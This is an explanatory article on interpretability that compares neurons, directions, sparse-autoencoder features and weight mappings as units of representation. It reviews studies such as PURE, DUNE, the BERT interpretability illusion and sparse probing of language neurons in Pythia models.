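# Neurons and input-output mappings as units for analysing representation in neural networks

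## What a unit of representation is

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program produces the outputs its builders want. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky pointed out in *Proper treatment of connectionism* that training supplies example inputs and the desired outputs, but no target values for the hidden units, which lie between the network's input and output. An analyst therefore has to work out after training what, if anything, the hidden units represent.

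Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, want to be able to claim that some part of a network stands for dogs, French text, or a plural subject. They first have to decide what counts as a part. This choice of *unit of analysis* matters because the same network can look orderly under one choice and chaotic under another. The oldest choice is the single neuron. Another is an input-output mapping, the function by which a set of weights turns its inputs into its output. These weights may make up part of one neuron, a whole neuron, or many neurons together.

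### What a neuron computes

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is one number, the neuron's *activation*. With the most common textbook nonlinearity, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the formula is

a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

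*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives the example of a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, no bias, and inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive. A second neuron in the same layer has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. The same inputs give it a sum of about −3.02, which ReLU sets to 0.

The arithmetic shows why it is hard to assign a meaning to a single activation. The inputs (1.96, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.66) would also give the first neuron an activation of about 0.67, so the activation alone is not enough to tell which input occurred. This loss of detail is normal, because a detector has to group different cases together. It becomes a problem for the analyst when the cases that a neuron merges are unrelated.

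In image networks, the word "neuron" usually refers to a filter, which applies one set of weights at every position of the image and produces a map of activations. Some researchers call that a channel and use "neuron" only for a single position within the map.

Language models need a little more machinery. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token position, the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write one layer, with a rescaling step left out, as two additions to that vector:

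h′ = h + Attn(h), then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′).

The attention module, Attn, moves information between token positions. The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, and computes

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂.

The matrix W₁ expands the vector, typically to four times its length (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*). The function σ, either ReLU or a similar but smoother function, then acts on each entry separately, and W₂ maps the result back to the original length. A language model's "neurons" are usually the entries of the expanded vector. Each neuron's incoming weights are a row of W₁, and a column of W₂ determines what it adds to the residual stream.

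### Why neurons were the first candidates

The idea that single neurons carry meanings comes from neuroscience. The neurophysiologist Horace Barlow wrote the classic statement of it in 1972, as a "neuron doctrine" for perceptual psychology. He proposed that a perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which stands for a pattern of events about as complex as what a single word describes. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* recounts the reasoning that if artificial networks worked this way, interpreting them would be fairly straightforward, because one could list a network's features by listing its neurons.

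Smolensky argued instead, in a chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), that a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and that each unit takes part in many patterns. On this view, a single unit stands for something finer-grained than a concept, and asking what it means is a bit like asking what the third letter of a word means. He kept this position in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (1987).

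Later experiments gave some support to each side. Feucht and Bau describe work from David Bau's doctoral research in which units of a network trained to classify scenes responded consistently to planes, heads or fur. Neurons in language models have been harder to interpret. Feldhus and Kopf describe an experiment by Bills and colleagues, who had GPT-4 write a description of every neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and then had a language model predict each neuron's activations from its description. Only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons, a third of one per cent, scored 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Errors by the describing or predicting model may explain some of the low scores, but the result gives little support to the view that neurons have clear meanings.

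### When a layer's axes are arbitrary

We have a mathematical reason to doubt that some coordinates are meaningful units of representation. Suppose a layer produces a vector h and the next step multiplies it by a matrix W. If we rotate h by a matrix R and replace W with WR⁻¹, the output is still WR⁻¹Rh = Wh. The rotation can change every coordinate of h without changing the network's behaviour, so the original coordinates can't be more meaningful than the rotated ones.

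*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) gives the example of a network with a three-dimensional hidden vector, which might encode "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). An equivalent network could encode the same concepts as (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1). Each position has one meaning in the first network, but the first position in the second network varies with all three concepts, taking the value 0.5 for "noun", 1.5 for "singular" and 6 for "animal".

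The trick fails once a nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). An element-wise nonlinearity therefore singles out the neuron axes, and researchers describe such a layer as having a *privileged basis*. The expanded vector inside an MLP layer has a privileged basis, but the residual stream doesn't, at least in the idealised form written above. Neuron 300 of an MLP layer is therefore a reasonable candidate for having a meaning, while position 300 of the residual stream is a poor one.

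A privileged basis makes it reasonable to expect training to align concepts with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. Solinsky and Pakhomov point out that the nonlinearity only somewhat encourages this alignment.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Judging whether a neuron's meaning is tidy requires a standard for what counts as one meaning. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts. Their example is the word "bank", which may refer to a financial institution or the side of a river, depending on the surrounding sentence. The concept "financial institution" is the same in every sentence where it appears. The meaning has to stay stable, but the word or image that carries it may vary. The definition also allows for concepts that a network uses and that people have no name for.

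A *polysemantic* neuron responds to two or more unrelated concepts. Under the survey's formal definition, the neuron must respond strongly to each concept, and changing its activation must also alter the behaviour connected with each one. It's easy to show only the strong responses, because observing what activates a neuron takes far less effort than intervening on it.

The leading explanation is *superposition*, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. A feature, in the survey's usage, is a structure in a layer's activations that predicts a concept's presence and affects the behaviour tied to it. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others. For example, two neurons can represent three features using directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Projecting the activations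 onto the first feature's direction gives 1 when only that feature is present and −0.5 when only one of the others is. A ReLU then changes the −0.5 to 0, so the features can be read without error as long as they occur one at a time. If the first feature occurs together with one of the others, the result is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore causes few errors when features are rare, but it makes neurons harder to analyse because none corresponds to a single feature. In this example, the first neuron's activation changes with all three.

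Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. The rotated example has only three concepts, "noun", "singular" and "animal", in three dimensions, and every position still mixes them. Solinsky and Pakhomov accordingly attribute polysemanticity to the choice of basis, whereas Barez and colleagues attribute it mainly to superposition. The survey does note that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and it cites a result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The disagreement matters in practice because a change of coordinates can recover one concept per axis if the choice of basis is the cause. Under superposition there are more features than axes, so no change of coordinates can do this, and the analyst needs more units than the layer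 has neurons.

Smolensky's term "distributed representation" covers two ideas, which Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* (2023) separates as composition and superposition. In composition, a red circle is a pattern over a unit for colour and a unit for shape, each of which keeps its own meaning. In superposition, the units themselves are shared. A network can therefore represent things by patterns over many neurons and still have neurons that are easy to interpret.

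### Many inputs to one output, and one input to many

Arguments about units often run together three situations that need different names.

*Several inputs produce one output with one meaning.* A house has a button at the front door and another at the back, and both ring the same chime. Either way, someone is at the door. A famous case from neuroscience, which Feucht and Bau retell, is a neuron in a human brain that fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry dressed as Catwoman, for drawings of her and for her written name, and didn't fire for other famous actors. The variety of inputs is the whole attraction here, since it suggests that the neuron tracks a person and not a visual pattern. (Feucht and Bau add that Gabriel Kreiman, one of the original researchers, has since come to doubt this line of work.)

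Several inputs can produce the same output, which then has several meanings. If an oven that has finished and a freezer with its door open give the same beep, whoever hears it has to look around the kitchen to find out what it means. Similarly, a polysemantic neuron's activation alone doesn't determine which concept is present, and later layers need other activations to distinguish the possibilities.

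The line between these two situations is less firm than the examples suggest. "Something in the kitchen needs attention" covers both beeps, so an analyst could claim that the beep has one meaning after all. The test is whether the broader description predicts when the beep sounds. This one is too broad, because an overflowing sink also needs attention but doesn't beep. Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and split one meaning into several. Feucht and Bau pass on a suggestion from Wes Gurnee and colleagues that a small language model may have one feature for text in capitals, where a larger one has separate neurons for acronyms, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. Whether "capitals" is one concept or three therefore depends partly on the network under study.

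*One input leads to different outputs in different contexts.* If a staircase lamp has a switch at the bottom and another at the top, flicking the bottom switch up can turn the lamp on or off, depending on the position of the top one. The wiring is not random, and neither is a network with fixed weights, where the complete input determines every activation. "One input" here means one part of the input, such as the word "bank", and the context is the rest of the input. It can also mean one internal activation. In another of Bau's experiments, the researchers used a network that generates pictures and switched on its units for doors at chosen places in the image. Extra doors appeared where a door made sense, but switching on the same units in the sky produced nothing.

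This last case shows that a unit can respond consistently to one kind of input while its effect on the output varies. The door units responded reliably to doors, but their effect depended on the rest of the picture.

### The candidate units and the usual tests

Neurons have the advantage of already being part of the network, so analysts don't have to train anything to find them. A *direction* is a weighted combination of the activations in one layer that the analyst treats as a single unit. Projecting the activations onto the direction measures how strongly the unit is present. Barez and colleagues regard the view that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

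A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a model trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. In Solinsky and Pakhomov's version, the dictionary has 32 entries for every dimension of the original vector. The SAE keeps only the k strongest entries, sets the rest to zero, and is trained to minimise the squared error of the vector it rebuilds from those k entries. Each entry corresponds to a direction, and there can be far more directions than neurons, which is necessary for representing features in superposition. Solinsky and Pakhomov acknowledge that people still have to judge whether an SAE has found the network's own basic concepts.

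Neurons, directions and SAE features are identified in a network's activations, which change with every input, whereas a *mapping* is identified in its weights, which stay fixed after training. Joshua Clancy explicitly proposes defining representation in terms of mappings, using units he calls "inouts". Transcoders use a similar idea in practice, replacing an MLP layer with an approximation of its mapping that is easier to interpret.

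Researchers rely on a few tests, whatever the unit. The simplest is to collect *top activating examples*, the inputs on which a unit's activation is highest, and look for what they share. This test doesn't show how the unit affects the network's output, and it leaves out inputs that activate the unit less strongly. A neuron may be quite specific at its highest activations but respond to many different kinds of input at half that strength.

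*Ablation* replaces a unit's activation or weights with zero or an average and measures what changes. When Bau and his colleagues removed a single "snow" unit from their scene classifier, accuracy on ski resorts fell by 9 to 10 per cent. A small drop is harder to interpret, because other parts of the network may compensate for the missing unit. *Steering* changes an activation along a direction to see how the output shifts, as with the doors. If the output shifts as intended, the direction can influence that behaviour, but Barez and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the network represents the concept only there.

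*Attribution* estimates how much one part of a network contributed to another part's activation or to the output, often without changing the network. It takes much less computation than ablating thousands of units one by one, but it is less reliable. According to the survey, different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and some methods' explanations barely change when the network's weights change.

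## An image neuron that answers to lipstick and wild boar

ResNet-50 is an image classifier that assigns each photograph to one of a thousand categories. Its next-to-last layer has 2,048 neurons, and one of them, neuron 1929, responds strongly both to pictures of lipstick and to pictures of wild boar. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) used this neuron to show how an analyst might split a polysemantic neuron into parts that each have one meaning. Solinsky and Pakhomov still cite neuron 1929 as a typical case.

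PURE rests on the assumption that different lower-layer neurons detect lipstick and boar, since the two look nothing alike, and that neuron 1929 has two meanings because two separate circuits feed into it. If that is right, an analyst can tell the meanings apart by checking which lower-layer neurons drove the activation.

### How PURE splits a neuron

Dreyer and colleagues first collected the 100 images that activated the neuron most, out of a test set from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each image they then computed how much every neuron in the layer below had contributed:

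Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

Aₖ is the activation of the neuron under study, and Aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the layer below. The derivative ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ measures how much Aₖ would change if Aᵢ rose slightly. For an active ReLU neuron, this derivative is the weight on Aᵢ, so the contribution is that weight times Aᵢ.

In the previous section, the inputs (1.96, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.66) both gave the neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 an activation of about 0.67. Their contribution vectors, (0.67, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.67), are perpendicular.

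Dreyer and colleagues then cluster the 100 contribution vectors with k-means, which starts with k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. They mostly use k = 2 and call each resulting centre a "virtual neuron". To interpret the neuron's response to a new image, they compute the image's contribution vector and assign it to the nearest centre, which for neuron 1929 means either "lipstick" or "boar". The network still has only one neuron 1929, since the virtual neurons exist only in the analysis.

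### How good the split is

To judge the results, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that mattered for the neuron and passed the crop through CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images paired with text. CLIP turns each crop into a vector, and crops with similar content should get nearby vectors. A good split therefore gives small distances within each cluster and large distances between clusters.

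Dreyer and colleagues compared PURE with two alternatives. One, from O'Mahony and colleagues, clusters the activations of the neuron's whole layer instead of the contributions to the neuron. The other clusters the crops with DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. Dreyer and colleagues treated DINOv2 as a near-ideal visual sorter, although it requires more computation because it needs the crops and an additional network. On ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, PURE separated the crops better than activation clustering did and came close to DINOv2. PURE also did better than activation clustering on ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, and with three, four or five clusters.

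Many neurons' images were already similar to one another. For example, neuron 1498 responds to lines and neuron 712 to the structure of coral, so dividing either neuron's images in two produces two similar groups. When Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP itself to divide every ResNet-50 neuron's crops into two groups, a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons showed a large improvement, so neuron 1929 belongs to a sizeable minority.

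It is hard to say how many meanings some neurons have. Dreyer and colleagues describe the two halves of neuron 1506 as white spots on dark round objects and white spots on bird wings, and call them more related than lipstick and boar. Solinsky and Pakhomov describe the same neuron as responding to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. We could count one, two or three meanings, depending on whether we go by the pattern or the object that carries it.

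### Why contributions separate meanings better than activations

Neuron 1028 responds to vegetation on the horizon. Two of its top images might both show a line of trees, one with an aeroplane above it and the other with a boat in front. The activations of the whole layer reflect the aeroplane and the boat as well as the trees, so clustering by activations can separate the two images even though they activated neuron 1028 for the same reason. A contribution vector mostly leaves out the aeroplane and the boat, because lower-layer neurons with little influence on neuron 1028 get a contribution near zero, however active they are.

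Dreyer and colleagues checked this on the top 50 images for every neuron in the layer. Pairs of images whose crops were similar according to CLIP also tended to have similar contribution vectors. The correlation was weaker for activation vectors.

Contributions don't remove the problem entirely. Many of the top images for neuron 614 come from the single category "lacewing", and many of those for neuron 1055 come from "buckeye". Images from one category have very similar vectors, so k-means puts them in one cluster and all the other images in the second, whatever they show. This happened with both contributions and activations.

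### Several routes or several meanings

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) reported neurons in CLIP that each respond to one subject in photographs, drawings and images of its written name. Neuron 244, in the next-to-last layer of one version, responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comics and drawings of him, and the word "spider". OpenAI's announcement of the work, *multimodal neurons*, compares this neuron to the human one that fired for Halle Berry. Inception v1, an older image network, has a neuron that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) says that Ghiasi and colleagues identified CLIP features for death and for music whose images have no visual similarity.

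These neurons pose a problem for PURE's assumption. A photograph of Spider-Man and the printed word "spider" share few shapes or colours. Unless the layer below has already merged the two, different lower-layer neurons will carry them to neuron 244, and k-means could split that neuron just as it splits neuron 1929. Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP only for evaluation and didn't try to split its neurons, so their results don't show whether this would happen. But separate clusters of contributions are direct evidence only of separate routes. An analyst needs a further reason to say that the routes carry different meanings.

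One such reason is that no single description of the lipstick and wild boar neuron passes the prediction test from the previous section. "Lipstick or wild boar" is a list, and it gives no basis for predicting a third item. By contrast, "anything to do with Spider-Man" predicts that neuron 244 will respond to a Spider-Man comic it hasn't been tested on. That description is still too narrow, because neuron 244 also responds to photographs of ordinary spiders. "Spider-related" fits better, but it groups a superhero with an animal.

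Another clue is whether the rest of the network has to separate the cases again. Neuron 1929 changes the category scores in the same proportions for lipstick and for a boar, so other neurons have to distinguish the two. By contrast, CLIP often doesn't need to distinguish a thing from its name, and sometimes fails to when it should. Goh and his colleagues documented "typographic attacks", in which a written label attached to an object makes the network classify the object as whatever the label names. That error is easier to understand if the written word and the object produce nearly the same internal state.

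Evaluation with CLIP can't replace these tests. Neuron 271 of ResNet-50 appears to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. If so, the neuron has only one meaning, but CLIP still sorts the neuron's images into windmills and dogs. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage of CLIP, and ask whether a split should follow what looks different to an observer or what differs for the model. They suggest human feedback and more controlled tests as future work.

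### From virtual neurons to real ones

PURE also requires the analyst to choose the number of clusters, and two is too few for neurons 141 and 1177, which seem to have three meanings each. Like other tests that use only top activating examples, it leaves out a neuron's weaker responses. Virtual neurons aren't part of the network, so researchers can't switch one off to test its effect.

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, modified the network itself to split channels that respond to more than one concept. They looked for channels of ResNet-50 that mattered to two image categories and averaged the contribution vectors within each category. They then took the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 when vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. They counted a channel as polysemantic if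 the similarity was below 0.5. Channel 1660, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, scored 0.47. It would not have counted as polysemantic with a threshold of 0.45, so the classification depends on the threshold as well as the network.

Hesse and colleagues replaced such a channel with two new ones, one for each category. They removed from each the connections that mattered mainly for the other category. Both new channels kept the connections that belonged to neither category, so a third channel subtracted these once to avoid counting them twice. The combined output exactly matched the original channel's.

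Across all the polysemantic channels found in the layer, the first new channel averaged 114 per cent of the original activation on images from its own category and −9 per cent on images from the other. The second averaged 125 and −21 per cent. The new channels separate the two categories well, but the method needs category labels and handles only two meanings at a time.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Hesse, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) drops both requirements. It replaces k-means with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups of points, leaves out ambiguous points and determines the number of groups itself. Each group becomes a subunit with its own incoming weights. If an input matters clearly more to one group, that group's subunit gets the input's whole weight. If several groups stand out, their subunits split the weight equally, and if none does, all the subunits split it equally.

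For the two routes described earlier, this rule splits the neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 into subunits with weights (0.34, −0.01, 0) and (0, −0.01, 1.01). For the input (0.2, 0.4, 0.6), the subunits produce 0.064 and 0.602, which add up to 0.666, the same sum as before the split. The subunits' weights always add up to the original weights, so the network's outputs stay the same for every input. Joshua Clancy's term "inout" also covers mappings smaller than a neuron, such as these subunits.

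Bağcı and colleagues tested the method mainly on DINOv2, this time as the network under study. The table compares the original units with DUNE's subunits and with a control that split the weights at random into the same number of parts. Coherence measures how similarly the network represents the 100 images that activate a unit most. Prediction measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation across all the test images, including those that activate it weakly.

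| Units | Coherence (%) | Prediction (correlation, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| Random split | 35.7 | 13.4 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 |

The random split shows that having more units isn't enough to explain the gain. The prediction score also partly addresses the objection about top images, but a correlation of 0.34 is modest, and a single concept still leaves most of a subunit's behaviour unexplained.

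The number of meanings still depends partly on the analyst, who no longer chooses the number of clusters directly but does set the minimum group size that HDBSCAN requires. Bağcı and colleagues set it to 1,000 by default and sometimes lowered it to get more subunits. In one configuration the algorithm split 673 of the layer's 768 units, a far larger share than the few hundred of 2,048 in ResNet-50, though the networks and methods differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The DINOv2 units are also outputs of an MLP layer with no nonlinearity of their own, and the argument about arbitrary axes gives little reason to expect such units to have one meaning each.

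Because the subunits are real, researchers can intervene on them. Bağcı and colleagues took a model that writes captions for photographs and tried to make it leave out one object, such as a cake, while still mentioning the others. At the setting that best balanced the two aims, silencing the relevant subunits removed the object from 69 per cent of captions and preserved 56 per cent of the other objects. Silencing whole neurons, at its own best setting, removed the object from 55 per cent of captions and preserved 41 per cent of the others. Subunits therefore offer finer control than neurons, although nearly half of the other objects still disappeared.

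### Splitting neurons in language models

Bağcı and colleagues also applied DUNE to small language models. In the 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, they split one unit that responded to chemical, biological and software-related text into 19 subunits, some of which responded to much narrower themes. The outputs again stayed the same, but some sparse autoencoders and transcoders scored higher than DUNE on three of the four interpretability tests.

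In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) divided up the descriptions of a neuron instead of its weights. They gave GPT-4o the texts that activated a neuron most and asked for broad explanations, which it then broke into single conditions, such as "activates when the '#' symbol appears in Python comments". HDBSCAN grouped conditions with similar wording, and GPT-4o rewrote one explanation from each group up to five times. Another language model predicted the neuron's activations from each version, as in the GPT-2 XL experiment, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations on held-out texts.

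Liu and colleagues studied four layers in each of three models, with 200 frequently active neurons per layer. The ranges below cover the four layers.

| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Rewriting improved the score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, which shows that feedback from real activations helps. It doesn't show that several explanations predict a neuron better than one, because the only scored baseline was the same system without the rewriting step. Liu and colleagues used only examples to compare their explanations with those of an earlier method.

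The counts of meanings are less reliable than the scores. For neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama, the system gave three meanings: the word "Rolla", a town in Missouri; towns known for a notable institution or event; and the names of any towns. Each meaning includes the one before it, so they look more like three guesses at how broad a single concept is than three unrelated concepts. The six explanations for neuron 8893 also overlap, since all concern programming and several concern comments or the symbol "#". The system groups conditions by their wording, so it can count one meaning several times when GPT-4o describes it in different ways. It also provides no evidence about whether different inputs reach the neuron by different routes.

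## Text neurons whose meaning does or does not hold across datasets

An analyst has to choose a collection of inputs to use in describing a neuron. Dreyer and colleagues used ImageNet, while Liu and colleagues pooled chat logs and web pages. Neither choice shows whether another collection would have led to the same description. Two older experiments on language models, from 2021 and 2023, address that question and seem at first to disagree.

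### One unit of BERT, three descriptions

BERT is a language model from 2018 that researchers often use to turn sentences into vectors. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave it 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they kept the final layer's vector at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. They called each of the vector's 768 positions a neuron, but these are positions in the residual stream, not the MLP neurons defined earlier.

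Neuron 221 would seem to have a clear meaning in any one dataset viewed alone, but that meaning differs between datasets. In the Quora questions, it was most active for questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, the sentences that activated it most began with a date and reported an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

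To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for a pattern in each of many sets of ten sentences. A pattern could be a topic, a phrase or a structural property such as length. Some sets contained the ten sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron, some contained the top ten along a random direction in the same space, and some were drawn at random. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

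| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four collections, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Random directions looked as meaningful as the neurons, which is the more damaging result. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), concludes that a convincing description in this setting doesn't distinguish a model's coordinate from a random direction. It also points out that the paper reporting these results gives no confidence intervals. With so few sets, the true rates for neurons and random directions could easily differ by ten percentage points, but chance probably doesn't explain the gap between either rate and 14 per cent.

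### Where the patterns came from

The first of three causes Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed is that each dataset covers only a narrow range of English. A simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from, using the sentence's vector. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore lie in different regions of the space for Quora and Wikipedia.

A second cause explains why there are patterns at all. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction often resemble one another. If a cluster of mathematics questions sits at the edge of the space, it can fill the top ten for every direction that points towards it. Moving along such a direction elsewhere in the space needn't make sentences more mathematical.

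To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar they were to their nearest neighbours. These similarities overlapped more for sets with a pattern (0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for sets without one (0.010). Both scores are low, and the difference was statistically significant overall but not within either Wikipedia collection. The evidence for the second cause is therefore weaker than for the first.

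The third cause is the annotators themselves. One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

Unusual sentences also took up many of the top places. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. But the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most distant 10 per cent of sentences.

The researchers found some regularities that held across collections. They sorted the sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron–word pairs passed this test. Chance would give 1.7 per cent, because only 2 of the 120 possible orderings of five groups steadily rise or fall. 1.9 per cent of pairs passed in all four collections, which is also far more than chance would give. Some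 directions therefore track something general, but the sentences that activate them most are a poor guide to what it is.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) examined neurons that help to identify machine-written text. One neuron's activation rose with longer words in one generator's text and fell with them in another's, so the description "responds to long words" would be right only for the first generator.

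### A neuron for French

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead chose a concept first and then searched for a neuron that matched it. They studied MLP neurons in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Their method, *sparse probing*, builds on the probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from a network's activations. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer. A k-sparse probe can use at most k of them, so with k = 1 the search has to find the single neuron that best predicts the property. Averaged over models and features, the best one-neuron probes had an F1 score of 0.83, against 0.57 for randomly chosen neurons. F1 combines two measures:

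F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For French, precision is the share of the passages the probe labels French that are French, and recall is the share of all French passages that it labels French. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron responds to something narrower than French, such as French nouns. Low precision with high recall suggests that the neuron responds to a broader concept or is polysemantic.

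The language passages came from European Parliament proceedings in nine languages. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and trained the probe on the averages. A neuron that responds only to French nouns would also have a high average on French passages, so they then recorded the activation on every token. The neuron they had found was active almost only on tokens in French text.

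Such a neuron could help the model with tokens that several languages share. For example, "on" is usually a preposition in English and a pronoun in French, so different words tend to follow it. Attention can bring in information about the language from the surrounding text, and a neuron that is active only in French can pass that information on to later layers. Gurnee and colleagues compared each token's activations across contexts and found neurons whose response to the same token depends on the language. Their clearest example is a neuron in the one-billion-parameter model that responds to the keyword "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that keyword.

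They also tested the neurons' effects by setting one neuron to zero on every token and measuring the loss, the model's error in predicting the next token. In the 70-million-parameter model, this raised the loss on French by 8 per cent on average and left other languages almost unchanged. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, zeroing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent.

### What the difference with size shows

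The smaller model has 12,288 MLP neurons and the larger one has 524,288, about 43 times as many. The effect of the ablation was 40 times smaller in the larger model. With only two models, these ratios may be similar by coincidence, but the result shows that the larger model depends much less on the ablated neuron.

This result doesn't show that the larger model's neuron is less specific to French. Other neurons may compensate for its removal, and the larger model may have separate neurons for different kinds of French text. The probe also selects the neuron that best identifies French, which may not be the neuron that matters most for predicting French text.

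A follow-up, *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023), found that a German neuron in the 70-million-parameter model became a good detector of German before the rest of the network came to depend on it. By checkpoint 13 of training, the neuron separated German from English with an F1 of 0.9. Replacing its activation with its average on English text raised the loss on German by only 0.4 per cent at checkpoint 20, but by more than 10 per cent at checkpoint 100.

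Quirke and colleagues also found 229 neurons that reached an F1 of at least 0.85 for detecting German at some point in training. Many soon lost this ability, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence about what a neuron responds to.

The findings about the French neuron and BERT's neuron 221 are compatible because the two experiments selected units differently. Bolukbasi and colleagues drew random positions from a vector with no privileged basis, so we should expect neurons and random directions to give similar results, as Gurnee and colleagues also point out. Gurnee and colleagues selected the best match from thousands of MLP neurons, which do have a privileged basis. Their result shows that neurons with fairly stable meanings exist, but not that they are common.

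### Why top examples mislead

Some neurons in the same Pythia models seem to respond to one thing only when judged by their strongest activations. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model responds to "prime factors" and to many unrelated phrases. But when Gurnee and colleagues looked at its top 20 examples from 10 billion tokens, 16 were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Searching more text doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse, because the input that activates the neuron most strongly may appear more often and take up more of the top examples.

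Top examples also make it hard to tell how broad a concept is. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that is active for pets, and six test images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron responds to the first three. All three show pets, but all three also show animals, so both descriptions are right for every active image. Only the inactive images count against "animal", and a list of top examples leaves them out. (In the terms used above, both descriptions have perfect precision. Oikarinen and colleagues call this measure recall, because they predict the neuron from the concept and not the concept from the neuron.)

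They turned this idea into two tests of scoring methods. One test randomly removes half of a correct concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other adds labels, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. Only five of 18 scoring methods passed, including correlation, F1 and intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the number of inputs where the neuron is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. Scores based only on highly activating inputs failed, as did scores based on a mixture of top and random examples, which Bills and colleagues had used for GPT-2 XL.

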